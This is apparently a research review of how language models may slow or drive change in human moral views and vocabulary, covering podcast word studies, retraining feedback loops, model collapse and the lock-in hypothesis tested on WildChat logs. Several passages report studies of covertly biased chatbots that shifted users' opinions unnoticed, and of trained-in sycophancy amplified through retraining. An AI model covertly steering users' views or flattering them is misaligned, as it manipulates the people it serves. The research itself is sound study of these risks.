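Bender and colleagues and Weidinger and colleagues were concerned with language as much as with opinions, and researchers have studied language across whole populations. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024). Speech is better evidence than writing here because people can paste a model's words into a document without adopting them.

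Researchers estimated how often people would have used a word without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44 percent above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release, but it did not rise in sports podcasts.

An experiment with 496 people showed how this could happen. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

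Nobody in the game argued that "mug" was the better word, so the situation closely resembles that of a model that just repeats itself. A model that always called an unknown doctor "he" might spread that habit in the same way. Moral vocabulary could be harder to shift, however, because people have reasons to care about it. Few people would object to "mug", but a colleague may well correct a speaker who goes back to "he".

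The podcast data also give some reason to doubt that models suppress words. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favoured became more common in speech, but words it avoided did not become correspondingly rarer. A model that never used "queer" in its reclaimed sense might therefore do little to stop people using it that way. This reasoning applies less well to "he" and "they", which compete for the same place in a sentence, so a model that favours one could make the other rarer.

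Models may even speed up some changes. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) compared about 11 million words of podcast speech from before 2022 with a similar amount from afterwards. Words associated with AI became moderately more common, while their synonyms barely changed overall. Many of the AI-associated words were already growing more popular before ChatGPT, so the model may have amplified an existing trend. If moral language works similarly, a fixed model could speed up changes that began before its cutoff while slowing later ones.

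### What could counteract an outdated model

People also get their moral views from relatives, colleagues, churches and television, so an outdated chatbot is only one influence among many. But it can also reach people through those sources, since a journalist or a priest may use the same model. Yakura and colleagues illustrated this indirect influence with a simulation in which people copied their neighbours' choice of word. A source that never changed its word had much more influence if it was connected to many people than if it was an ordinary speaker, and it also affected people who had no direct contact with it. The simulation did not, however, include the equivalent of a social movement, a group of people just as committed to a new word who actively recruit others.

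Web search can correct outdated views more directly. A model trained on text from 2023 can retrieve an article published this morning and report what campaigners now think. This should help most when the user asks about a current controversy, and less when the outdated view is an unstated assumption. For example, a request for a lamb recipe gives the model no reason to look up recent arguments about eating animals.

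Models will also often give another point of view if users ask for one. When Shu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write from a conservative perspective, people who read its text became slightly more conservative than people who read Wikipedia's. But people have to suspect a slant before they ask for an alternative. According to Science News, about three quarters of the people who wrote with AI help found the biased suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect.

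Repeated slant is somewhat easier to notice. Users of Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it. This reaction might protect people against a company that promotes an unpopular policy, but it would protect them less against an assumption that nearly everyone shares. For example, few Americans would think a chatbot was biased because it had no moral objection to eating meat.

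Another objection is that a fixed model's influence does not build up over time. In seven weekly surveys, Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the covert chatbot's effect was growing. The effect also appeared larger among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey than among those whose conversations had offered one within a week, which suggests that it fades. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives some reason for caution, since its experiments found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased systems became more biased themselves.

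Even a constant pull would cause some stagnation. If acceptance of a practice is falling by one point a year and the model keeps it one point higher than it would otherwise be, society reaches each level of acceptance a year late. The delay lengthens only if the pull gets stronger. That could happen as public opinion moves further from the model's fixed position, but by then the model might sound so old-fashioned that people stop taking it seriously.

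Something like this may have happened to "delve". Yakura and colleagues found that, after its use peaked in mid-2024, it fell to 15 percent below the expected level in science and technology podcasts. People had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, so some speakers probably avoided it. But OpenAI had also replaced the model most people used with one that used the word less, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from people avoiding the word and how much from the update. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, remained more common than before.

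## Does retraining on text that models influenced push values further in one direction?

Retraining on text that earlier models influenced can have three effects. Suppose that 70 percent of what people write about eating meat treats it as acceptable, 29 percent expresses doubts, and 1 percent argues that farm animals should be able to sue their owners. A model trains on this text and then generates all the training text for its successor. The successor could reproduce the same shares, or it could lose the 1 percent. The third possible effect is runaway drift, in which the 70 percent share keeps rising with each version, for example to 75 percent and then to 80.

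### Why copying alone moves nothing

If a model expresses opinions in exactly the proportions it learned, its successor learns the same proportions. The mix of opinions in the training text then stays the same even after a hundred retrainings, which is closer to stagnation than to drift.

Rare views can disappear by chance. A random sample of 100 documents has a 37 percent chance of missing a view that appears in 1 percent of all documents. A model trained only on a sample without that view can't learn it or pass it on. Later rounds of training can't recover it and may lose other views too. Real training collections are much larger, so chance alone is likely to eliminate only views far rarer than 1 percent.

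Chance can also shift the balance between common views, but not in any consistent direction. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained small models on logic expressions such as "not ( True and False )", half of them true and half false. Each new model was trained only on its predecessor's output. After ten rounds, two of five runs had moved towards true expressions, one had moved towards false ones, and two had stayed balanced.

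Drift requires a push in the same direction in every round of retraining. A model can supply that push just by always giving the most likely answer, as when it calls every doctor of unknown gender "he". Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine a photo collection that labels two thirds of female healthcare workers as nurses and the rest as doctors. If a model trained on it labels every new female healthcare worker a nurse, and people post those labels online, the next collection will contain a larger share of nurses. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses would leave the share unchanged.

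Chatbots usually fall between these extremes. They choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour the likely ones. At a temperature of 0.8, which Briesch and colleagues used, a model that has learned to give two words probabilities of 70 and 30 percent picks the likelier one 74 percent of the time. If each model learned only from the previous model's output, that share would reach 93 percent after five rounds.

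Models also learn from people, however, and this limits the drift. Taori and Hashimoto proved that, however many rounds take place:

total amplification ≤ ((m + k) / m) × δ

Here m is the number of new examples that people supply each round, k is the number that the model supplies, and δ is the most by which a model exaggerates the bias in its training data. Suppose each model overstates the acceptance of meat in its training text by 2 points, and a quarter of the new text comes from the previous model. The first model is 2 points too high, which raises its successor's training text by half a point and makes the successor 2.5 points too high. The next is 2.63 points too high, and no later model exceeds 2.67. If models supply half the text, the limit is 4 points, and if they supply nine tenths, it is 20.

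The proof assumes that the model doesn't change what people write, so m counts only the *independent signal*, the part of the training data that would be the same if the model had never been deployed.

### Model collapse

Early research on these loops dealt mostly with quality and variety. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) credits the term *model collapse* to Shumailov and colleagues, whose 2024 Nature paper showed that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output gradually lose information about the original data. Their language experiments used OPT-125M, a very small model. Over successive generations, most of the models' text became more predictable, but some became very strange.

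Briesch and colleagues ran their main experiment for 50 rounds, starting from 10,000 different true expressions. When each model learned only from the previous model's output, the models produced fewer than ten different expressions by round 21 and only one by round 39. When the training data kept its old contents and a quarter of each round's additions were fresh, variety fell by only about 11 percent.

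Their results also show that the retraining loop strengthened whichever kind of expression was already more common. The first model produced about 20 percent fewer true expressions than its training data contained, but the share of true expressions then rose to 100 percent by round six. When the researchers started with only false expressions, the same process ended with only false ones.

The variety lost through repeated retraining depends on the share of text that comes from models. Kovač and colleagues ran 20 rounds of retraining on Twitter posts, adding fresh human posts each time. Quality and variety hardly changed when models supplied a sixteenth of the new text, fell more at an eighth and a quarter, and fell by about the same amount at every share of a half or more. Both fell much less on other collections, including one of Reddit posts.

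Model collapse could cause moral stagnation by removing rare views, even if the average opinion stays the same. Support for women's suffrage was once rare, and a model that had dropped such views would have presented the existing consensus as the whole range of opinion.

### Experiments on political and moral leanings

The clearest example of a growing political leaning comes from an old model, GPT-2. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained it on 1,518 American news articles, divided equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a replacement for each article, the next model was trained on the replacements, and the process continued for ten rounds. A separate program classified 53.7 percent of the first model's articles as right-leaning. That share rose to 67.6 percent by round six, then levelled off. About 35 percent were centrist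 throughout, so by then almost none were left-leaning.

GPT-2 already leaned this way before any of this training, when only about 5 percent of its articles were left-leaning. Wang and colleagues also had the models generate text without any random choice between words, and Taori and Hashimoto expect majorities to grow in that kind of setting. In their own experiments, toxic language increased over successive rounds, but much less when models chose words at random than when they searched for the most probable text.

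Kovač and colleagues found a different result with tweets by US senators. They built five collections, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and ran 20 rounds of retraining on each. Strong leanings in either direction weakened, a moderate left-wing leaning grew, and a moderate right-wing one reversed. Neutral tweets gradually replaced the most extreme ones.

The pretrained models' own leanings could explain the results of both experiments. Each round in Kovač and colleagues' loop started from a fresh pretrained model. If these models leaned mildly left of centre, they would shift every collection towards the same point, strengthening some leanings and weakening others. GPT-2 itself leaned right, which would explain why its articles moved right.

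*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested seven traits in newer models, including superstitious optimism, sycophancy and misanthropy. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. The researchers gave a model a trait by training it on a small set of examples, had it generate new text, trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and repeated the process. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

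Traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials in which the models learned from documents, the format closest to pretraining. In trials with question-and-answer data, the optimistic trait grew when the researchers started with 24 examples and faded when they started with 26. Ten attempts to repeat that growth with different random choices all failed. Models whose traits did grow often became incoherent, and one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

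These results are reassuring about unusual traits, but less so about common assumptions. Roe and colleagues' original model did not have the traits, so every fresh start pulled the loop back towards ordinary behaviour. But each fresh start would restore an assumption that is already widespread in pretraining text, such as that eating meat needs no defence. Roe and colleagues mention a theoretical result by Ren and colleagues in which repeated training amplifies the biases a model starts with. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports experiments that support this. Recursive training strengthened existing demographic associations with jobs such as software engineer and personal trainer, before the models' general language ability had clearly declined.

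None of these experiments tested whether a retraining loop speeds up a trend, because their human text came from a fixed collection, whereas moral opinion changes over time. If acceptance of meat is falling by one percentage point a year from 96 percent, a loop that favours the majority view would slow the fall. It would speed up the change only once critics had become the majority. For a model to exaggerate the trend before then, there would have to be some other mechanism, such as people preferring answers that sound a little ahead of their time.

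### When people choose which outputs survive

People publish only some of what models write, and their preferences can compound over repeated retraining. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of columns for and against a ban on fur farming, and editors accept 60 percent of those in favour and 40 percent of those against. The next model learns from the published columns, so 60 percent of the columns it writes support the ban. If the editors keep the same acceptance rates, 69 percent of the next published batch will support it, then 77 percent, and 88 percent by the fifth batch. The models in this example copy perfectly, so the editors' modest preference accounts for the whole shift.

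Selection can also limit the loss of quality when models are retrained on model outputs. Wang and colleagues cite research by Alemohammad and colleagues in which image generators' quality held up better when users picked out the good images. Whether selection helps or harms therefore depends on what people select for. Readers can easily spot a garbled paragraph, but they may not notice that they keep choosing answers that flatter them.

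Developers also select outputs when they train models on ratings. Roe and colleagues simulated this with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They treated the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When each round continued from the previous model, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, and the text remained fairly coherent. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. *Value Drifts* (2025) likewise found that direct preference optimization strengthened the preferred stance when earlier training already leaned towards it.

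Roe and colleagues assumed that users would always prefer the newest model, and no human made the choices. Real users might tire of a model that kept getting more cheerful. But the experiment shows that repeated training on preferences can push a model in one direction, which imitation usually doesn't do. A company that kept adjusting one model to its users' ratings would be more exposed to this drift than one that started again from a pretrained model each time.

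### When people move towards the model

Users may also change their own views. Glickman and Sharot tested one turn of this loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one experiment, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and leaned slightly towards sad. A system trained on their judgments leaned further towards sad, and new participants who saw its answers became more biased too.

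The system's exaggeration resembles the nurses and doctors example, because when faces are hard to read, the more common answer is the safer guess. The participants' reaction is a separate effect. It removes the protection in Taori and Hashimoto's proof, because the fresh human judgments now lean the same way as the system's. It is less clear how far this applies to moral views, which people have more reason to defend. People may even move away from what a model favors, as some speakers perhaps did when they stopped saying "delve".

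### How much new text comes from models

The size of any drift depends partly on how much of the training text comes from models. Recent estimates differ widely, mainly because they count different things. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam et al., 2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive as they first appeared. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) used Common Crawl, which mixes old pages with new ones. Search Engine Journal also reports an estimate from Graphite, a firm that advises websites on search rankings.

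| Source | Text covered | Date | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages, old and new | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, old and new | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
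| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages | First half of 2025 | Up to 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI-written | Early 2026 | 49.9% |

Most of these figures come from detectors, programs that look for wording typical of models. Detectors miss some machine-written text and flag some human text, and a simple correction for both is:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

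Visokay and colleagues tested a detector called Open Pangram on pages from before 2022, when models wrote almost nothing on the web, and it falsely flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages. It caught 72 percent of a standard set of English texts written entirely by AI. Given those two rates, if it flagged 25 percent of today's pages, the true share of machine-written pages would be about 30 percent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with a second detector for English and separate error rates for different kinds of page. Their figures for other languages are less certain, because Open Pangram caught only 36 percent of the machine-written text in their non-English tests.

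The gap between 10 and 32.8 percent for English pages is hard to explain. Bestvater and colleagues also used Open Pangram, but with a stricter threshold that flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. They reported the share of pages flagged, without correcting for pages involving AI that the threshold missed. If both figures were right for the same pages, the stricter threshold would have to miss about 70 percent of those involving AI. Visokay and colleagues also excluded very short pages, which may account for some of the difference.

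The estimates for new pages agree more closely, although Pew Research Center cautions that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date and that these are not a random sample. A developer who trains mainly on recent pages will probably collect a larger share of machine-written text, while one who favours well-known sites will collect a smaller share. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at 11.6 percent on the sites with the most important links, 27.5 percent on the least connected sites, and about 6 percent on American government and university sites.

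Under Taori and Hashimoto's formula, total drift would be at most 1.3 times a single model's error if models wrote 24 percent of the text, 1.5 times at 35 percent, and twice at 50 percent, assuming the rest of the text were independent of models. These limits are low enough to make runaway drift from machine-written text alone unlikely for now. But they will rise if the machine-written share of all pages keeps growing at its recent rate of 8 percentage points a year, which would bring it to half in late 2029.

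### Why influenced text is harder to count

The share of machine-written text is only a rough guide to how much a model's views feed back into the training data. If a fur farmer asks a chatbot to write a page defending fur farming, the page expresses the farmer's opinion even though the model wrote it. Counting that page as the model's influence would overstate the feedback.

Detectors also miss text by people whom a model has persuaded, such as the woman who wrote to her newspaper about veal. To count her letter as model-influenced, researchers would need to know what she would have written if she had never used a chatbot. They can use old web pages to measure a detector's false alarms, but not to estimate what she would have written, because opinions would have changed since 2022 even without chatbots.

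It is hard to tell from style whether a model wrote a text. Bestvater and colleagues found that the kind of dash chatbots favour had become about twice as common on web pages since 2023, and constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as common. Models may have written those sentences, or people may have picked up the habit, and we can't tell which from the counts. Even a strong detector result may not settle the question. Visokay and colleagues report that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its 2026 winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the review had reached no conclusion when they wrote.

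Even a modest influence on what people write themselves would raise the limit on drift. Suppose models write 35 percent of new text, and the people who write the rest have moved a fifth of the way towards the models' views. The models' stance then supplies 48 percent of the signal, and the limit on drift rises from about 1.5 times a single model's error to 1.9 times. If people had moved halfway, it would be about three times. To measure how far people have moved, researchers would have to follow model users over time and compare what they write on their own with the writing of similar people who have not used the model. A survey of web pages can't measure this.

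## Did updates to ChatGPT make users' ideas less varied?

Chat logs, unlike a survey of web pages, can show what people write to a model over months of use. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of logs to see whether people's ideas became less varied when a new version of the model behind ChatGPT arrived. On their main measure of variety, the trend turned downwards after all three updates they could test. The logs are much weaker evidence about why this happened or whether anybody's values changed.

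The analysis tests part of what Qiu and colleagues call the lock-in hypothesis. They suggest that models and users who keep learning from each other will eventually settle on false beliefs that opposing evidence will do little to change.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she suspects eating veal is wrong. The developer trains the next version on her conversation and many others, and that version is slightly more critical of eating veal. She asks it for its view, treats the answer as an independent second opinion, and becomes more confident. But the answer was partly based on her own opinion, and the next round of training includes conversations in which she expresses that opinion more confidently.

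Qiu and colleagues express this as a mathematical model with N participants, one AI and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each round has four steps:

1. Every participant takes a new measurement of the number, which is right on average but contains random error.
2. Every participant averages their own measurements so far, and becomes more confident as these accumulate.
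3. The AI combines its average with the people's latest beliefs, giving more weight to confident ones. It first multiplies each person's confidence by λ₁, which represents how strongly it learns from users.
4. Each person combines their own average with the AI's latest belief, after multiplying the AI's confidence by λ₂, which represents their trust in it.

The people never talk to each other, and they wrongly treat the AI's belief as independent of theirs. A λ of 1 means counting the other side's confidence in full, and a λ of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.

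Confidence that starts with the people reaches the AI multiplied by λ₁. The AI adds up the contributions of N − 1 people, and each person multiplies the total by λ₂. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, and the outcome depends on which side of this threshold the group falls:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

If N is 101, there are 100 people, and the group is exactly at the threshold when λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The product drops to 0.81 if both are 0.09 and rises to 1.21 if both are 0.11.

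Below the threshold, recycled confidence fades. At 0.81, 100 units come back as 81, then 66, and so on towards zero, so new measurements continue to matter and everyone's belief approaches the true number. Above the threshold, at 1.21, 100 units come back as 121, then 146, and after 20 trips about 4,500. A person's own measurements add only a constant amount of confidence each round, so the recycled confidence soon far outweighs them. The group becomes certain of a number that depends largely on its earliest errors.

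Qiu and colleagues checked this with 15 simulated groups on each side of the threshold. With a product of 0.9, the groups approached the truth, and with 1.1, every group settled on a false number. At exactly 1, they still moved towards the truth but were overconfident. (As printed, the theorem refers to each participant's average of their own measurements, which approaches the truth whatever the AI does. The proof deals with the combined beliefs, which is evidently what the researchers meant.)

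A group above the threshold ends in stagnation rather than runaway drift. Its belief stops near an early mistake, and later evidence hardly affects it.

Qiu and colleagues consider the threshold fairly easy to cross, because 100 people and an AI need only count slightly more than a tenth of each other's confidence. They add that people tend to discount opinions more as a group grows. Much depends on whether the AI does the same. If it divides a fixed amount of attention equally among its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's belief more than their own. Experiments on persuasion don't suggest that most people do this on moral questions. It is also unclear what would count as a new measurement of whether eating veal is wrong, though visiting a farm might come close.

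### A hundred simulated people

The researchers then replaced the numbers with opinions in words. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people's starting opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their views. One of the four topics was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not stepping down after a second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read opinions from the group and gave its own, and each simulated person then updated theirs. A larger model scored every opinion from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

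Opinions about Ginsburg began in two camps, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, they had gathered around 0.9. Opinions on the other topics also gathered near one end of the scale, and the pattern held across eight runs.

The instructions probably explain some of this. Qiu and colleagues told the simulated people that the authority was an expert and instructed them to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words instead of calling the issue complex. In one exchange, a simulated person who thought Ginsburg's pride had damaged her legacy consulted the authority once and concluded that her resilience justified staying. That person was supposed to have only "slightly elevated trust" in the authority. Real people seldom change sides so easily. The same small model played every part, so the group may have been converging on the model's own opinion of Ginsburg.

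An earlier simulation shows how much such results can depend on the design. In it, simulated users and a tutor shared a list of 100 statements, and the lowest-ranked statements dropped off as users added new ones. In two of three runs, a single topic eventually filled the whole list (research integrity in one run and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other). The effect disappeared when Qiu and colleagues removed the 100-statement limit, so they abandoned the design.

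### Measuring variety in real conversations

The real conversations come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset collected through two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to the release of their conversations. Qiu and colleagues' data run from April 2023 to May 2024 and contain 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. They removed 97,809 conversations that opened with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, because most of these came from people using the free site to power their own software.

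Next, they had a Llama model list the concepts that each user mentioned or implied. In one example, a user asks whether any government has studied "reality shifting", the supposed ability to move one's mind into other realities. The concepts for that user include "government", "spirituality" and "conspiracy theory". The full collection contained 5,446,744 concepts. GPT-4o-mini then picked out the 2.5 percent that were most value-laden, meaning related to morality, politics or religion.

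The researchers measured variety by using clustering software to arrange the concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups nearer the root. For any two concepts, they found the smallest branch that contained both. Veal and lamb might share a small branch about meat, whereas veal and divorce might share only a very large one. Their main measure, lineage diversity, compares the size of these shared branches with the size of the whole tree, on a logarithmic scale. It is 1 when the concepts are unrelated and 0 when they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a set of conversations would score 0.5 if its concepts all came from different parts of one branch of a thousand.

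The researchers then checked whether the slope of the trend in variety changed on the day the site switched to a new version, a method called regression kink design. People's interests usually change gradually, so if variety had been rising for months and began to fall on the day of the switch, the new version would be a plausible cause. They could run this test for three switches, two between GPT-3.5-turbo versions and one between GPT-4 versions. They also followed the most active 1 percent of users to see whether the same person's variety fell more after updates than the passing of time would explain.

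They repeated each test five times, each time with a different measure of variety or a different selection of the data. A result is statistically significant here if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time.

| Test | Main measure | The five other measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations over the whole period | Fell | Broadly agreed |
| GPT-3.5-turbo conversations over the whole period | Rose | Mixed |
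| Slope after the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo | Turned downwards | All agreed |
| Slope after the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-turbo | Turned downwards | One agreed significantly, and one pointed the other way |
| Slope after the January 2024 version of GPT-4 | Turned downwards | Broadly agreed |
| The same active users after updates | Fell, but not significantly | All fell, two of them significantly |

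The rise for GPT-3.5-turbo is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. If the loop was steadily narrowing people's ideas about morality and politics, it should have done so for users of both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have divided their work between the cheaper and the more capable model, but they accept that this wouldn't explain such a difference in value-laden concepts. They also suggest that users may find more varied uses for a chatbot as they get to know it, which could offset any narrowing and make it hard to detect.

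The results for individual users are weaker than they first appear. Only two of the six measures gave significant results (p = 0.030 and 0.035), and the main measure did not (p = 0.07). None of the six would pass a strict correction for running six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. Qiu and colleagues also treat the two significant measures as secondary, because those measures ignore how closely related two topics are. All six measures pointed downwards, but they draw on overlapping conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

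In an earlier abstract, Qiu and colleagues wrote that observations of falling diversity in ChatGPT usage data had prompted the study. If those observations came from the same logs used to test the hypothesis, the test is less demanding.

### Did the new versions learn from these users?

For the loop to explain the change, the new versions must have learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced. The new versions probably didn't learn from WildChat's users, because the site used OpenAI's models through the API, and OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless a customer opts in. Qiu and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter as long as WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's. OpenAI does train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

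But the resemblance seems doubtful. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Even among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6 percent of WildChat conversations and 3.5 percent of Copilot ones. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that a free chatbot with no login might attract unusual users, such as people in countries where ChatGPT is banned or people who want explicit or prohibited content.

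A more serious problem is that the data cutoff did not change between versions. OpenAI's list of models gives September 2021 for both the June 2023 and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, and Microsoft gives the same month for the version before them. ChatGPT came out more than a year after that date, so its influence can't have been in the pretraining text of any of these versions. Yet the June 2023 switch produced some of the most consistent results in the study, so something other than newer pretraining text must have caused that change of slope.

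OpenAI may have used newer conversations or ratings in post-training, in which case a version of the loop would still exist. Qiu and colleagues' model is mainly about learning from users' preferences. But the logs don't show whether OpenAI did this. GPT-4 is more likely to have had newer pretraining text, because its January 2024 version belonged to the GPT-4 Turbo family, which OpenAI had given a more recent cutoff.

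### New features and new users

A new version can change what people write even if it learned nothing from them. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) describes the January 2024 version of GPT-4 as more thorough at tasks such as writing code and less prone to "laziness", or leaving tasks unfinished. If a chatbot finishes a task the first time, the user has less reason to write follow-up messages, which might have introduced other subjects. OpenAI announced the January version of GPT-3.5-turbo in the same post. If WildChat adopted both versions at about the same time, a single outside event, such as an election campaign, could have affected both results. Running the same test on dates when no version changed would show how often a bend appears anyway.

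Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found direct evidence in WildChat that switching models changes how people write. Users settled into habits of phrasing with GPT-3.5, but their phrasing shifted markedly when they moved to GPT-4, about as much as a typical user's does during early exploration. This effect needs no feedback loop, though it would probably be smaller for a routine update, which changes the model less than a move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

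The mix of users can change too. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users for up to six months in 2024 and found that individuals' habits hardly changed. Overall use changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers used Copilot differently from earlier users. In WildChat, requests to generate text grew from 22.8 percent of conversations to 55.3 percent between March 2023 and September 2024. This shift could easily alter the range of concepts, even if no user's interests had narrowed.

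A gradual change in who uses the site shouldn't produce a sudden bend in the trend, unless a new version attracted different people. Following the same users over time would rule that out, but Qiu and colleagues' results are weakest in that analysis. WildChat also identifies users only by a scrambled form of their internet address, so it may count two people in one house as one user, or one person with a laptop and a phone as two.

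Automated use is another possible cause. When Qiu and colleagues put the repetitive, software-generated conversations back into the data, support for their hypotheses became stronger, so any such conversations that their filter missed probably strengthened it too.

### Variety of subjects and variety of opinions

Even if updates did narrow what people wrote about, people's values may not have changed. Lineage diversity measures the range of subjects in a set of messages, so two people with opposite opinions on abortion are both counted as writing about the same subject. If every user came to accept eating meat but kept asking about the same range of subjects, the measure would stay the same. It would probably fall if users lost interest in religion and asked only about politics, even if nobody had changed their mind.

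The logs therefore don't test the mathematical model's prediction that people's beliefs converge. The simulation did measure positions on a question, but only those of simulated people. To test the prediction with real users, researchers could classify the stances users take in their messages and check whether these move closer to each other, and to ChatGPT's stance, after an update.

No one seems to have repeated the original analysis directly, and the 2026 studies mostly give reasons to interpret WildChat cautiously. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and propose randomized experiments. An AI company could move some users to a new version, keep others on the old one for a few months, and then compare the two groups' opinions. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Such an experiment would rule out elections,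 seasons and newcomers as explanations. To separate the effect of newer data from that of new features, the company would also need two versions that differed only in their training data.

### How frequent updates could cause stagnation

The simplest explanation for stagnation is that a language model is updated too rarely, but the lock-in model describes how constant updating could cause it too. A developer who retrained every month on that month's text would have a language model that looked current. But if people had taken most of their opinions from the previous version, the new text would contain little that the language model hadn't already learned. Suppose a scandal about farm conditions then gave people reason to reconsider eating meat. Above the threshold, their new doubts would carry little weight against the confidence that the language model and its users had already built up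 in each other.

The AI in Qiu and colleagues' study updates in every round, so their results don't show what a longer retraining interval would do. Under the same assumptions, retraining half as often would probably delay lock-in rather than prevent it, because confidence that multiplies with each feedback cycle eventually exceeds confidence that only adds up. To prevent lock-in, the developer would have to make the model learn less from people it has influenced, or users would have to trust it less.

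*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies the speed of updating. In its model, people belong to two groups and talk mostly to members of their own, while an AI repeatedly averages everyone's opinions and feeds the result back. The larger group has too much influence, which the AI could correct by giving the smaller group's opinions more weight. If the AI updates slowly enough, a range of weightings improves the final shared estimate, even when the developer doesn't know exactly how divided the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. Above a certain speed, no such range exists, because the AI is mostly averaging opinions it has already shaped. People receive evidence only at the start, so their opinions settle at any updating speed, but fast updating makes it harder to ensure that they settle on a better answer than they would have reached without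 the AI.

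## How does the time between retrainings change the outcome?

The mathematics of retraining only partly supports the idea that rare updates cause stagnation and frequent ones cause drift. A longer interval makes a model slower to follow changes in moral views, but it also slows any drift. Where views end up, and whether they settle at all, usually depends on how strongly each model influences the text that trains its successor, while the interval mostly affects how soon they get there. The main exception is when the public reacts against the model.

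### Predictions that change what they predict

When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers take it and it fills up. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the study of such effects to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he argued that they made economic forecasting impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described.

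In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can come true even when people react to it. For example, a newspaper might forecast a candidate's share of the vote, and some voters might react to the forecast. If the actual result is plotted against every possible forecast from 0 to 100 percent, and the line has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast and the result are equal.

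Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the idea into machine learning, in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. They call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces. Retraining it on those data gives the same model back. A stable model need not be good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts the model. A chatbot that had persuaded everyone to share its mistaken view of veal would be stable.

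Perdomo and colleagues also proved when retraining leads to a stable model:

distance from the stable model after n retrainings ≤ ρⁿ × starting distance

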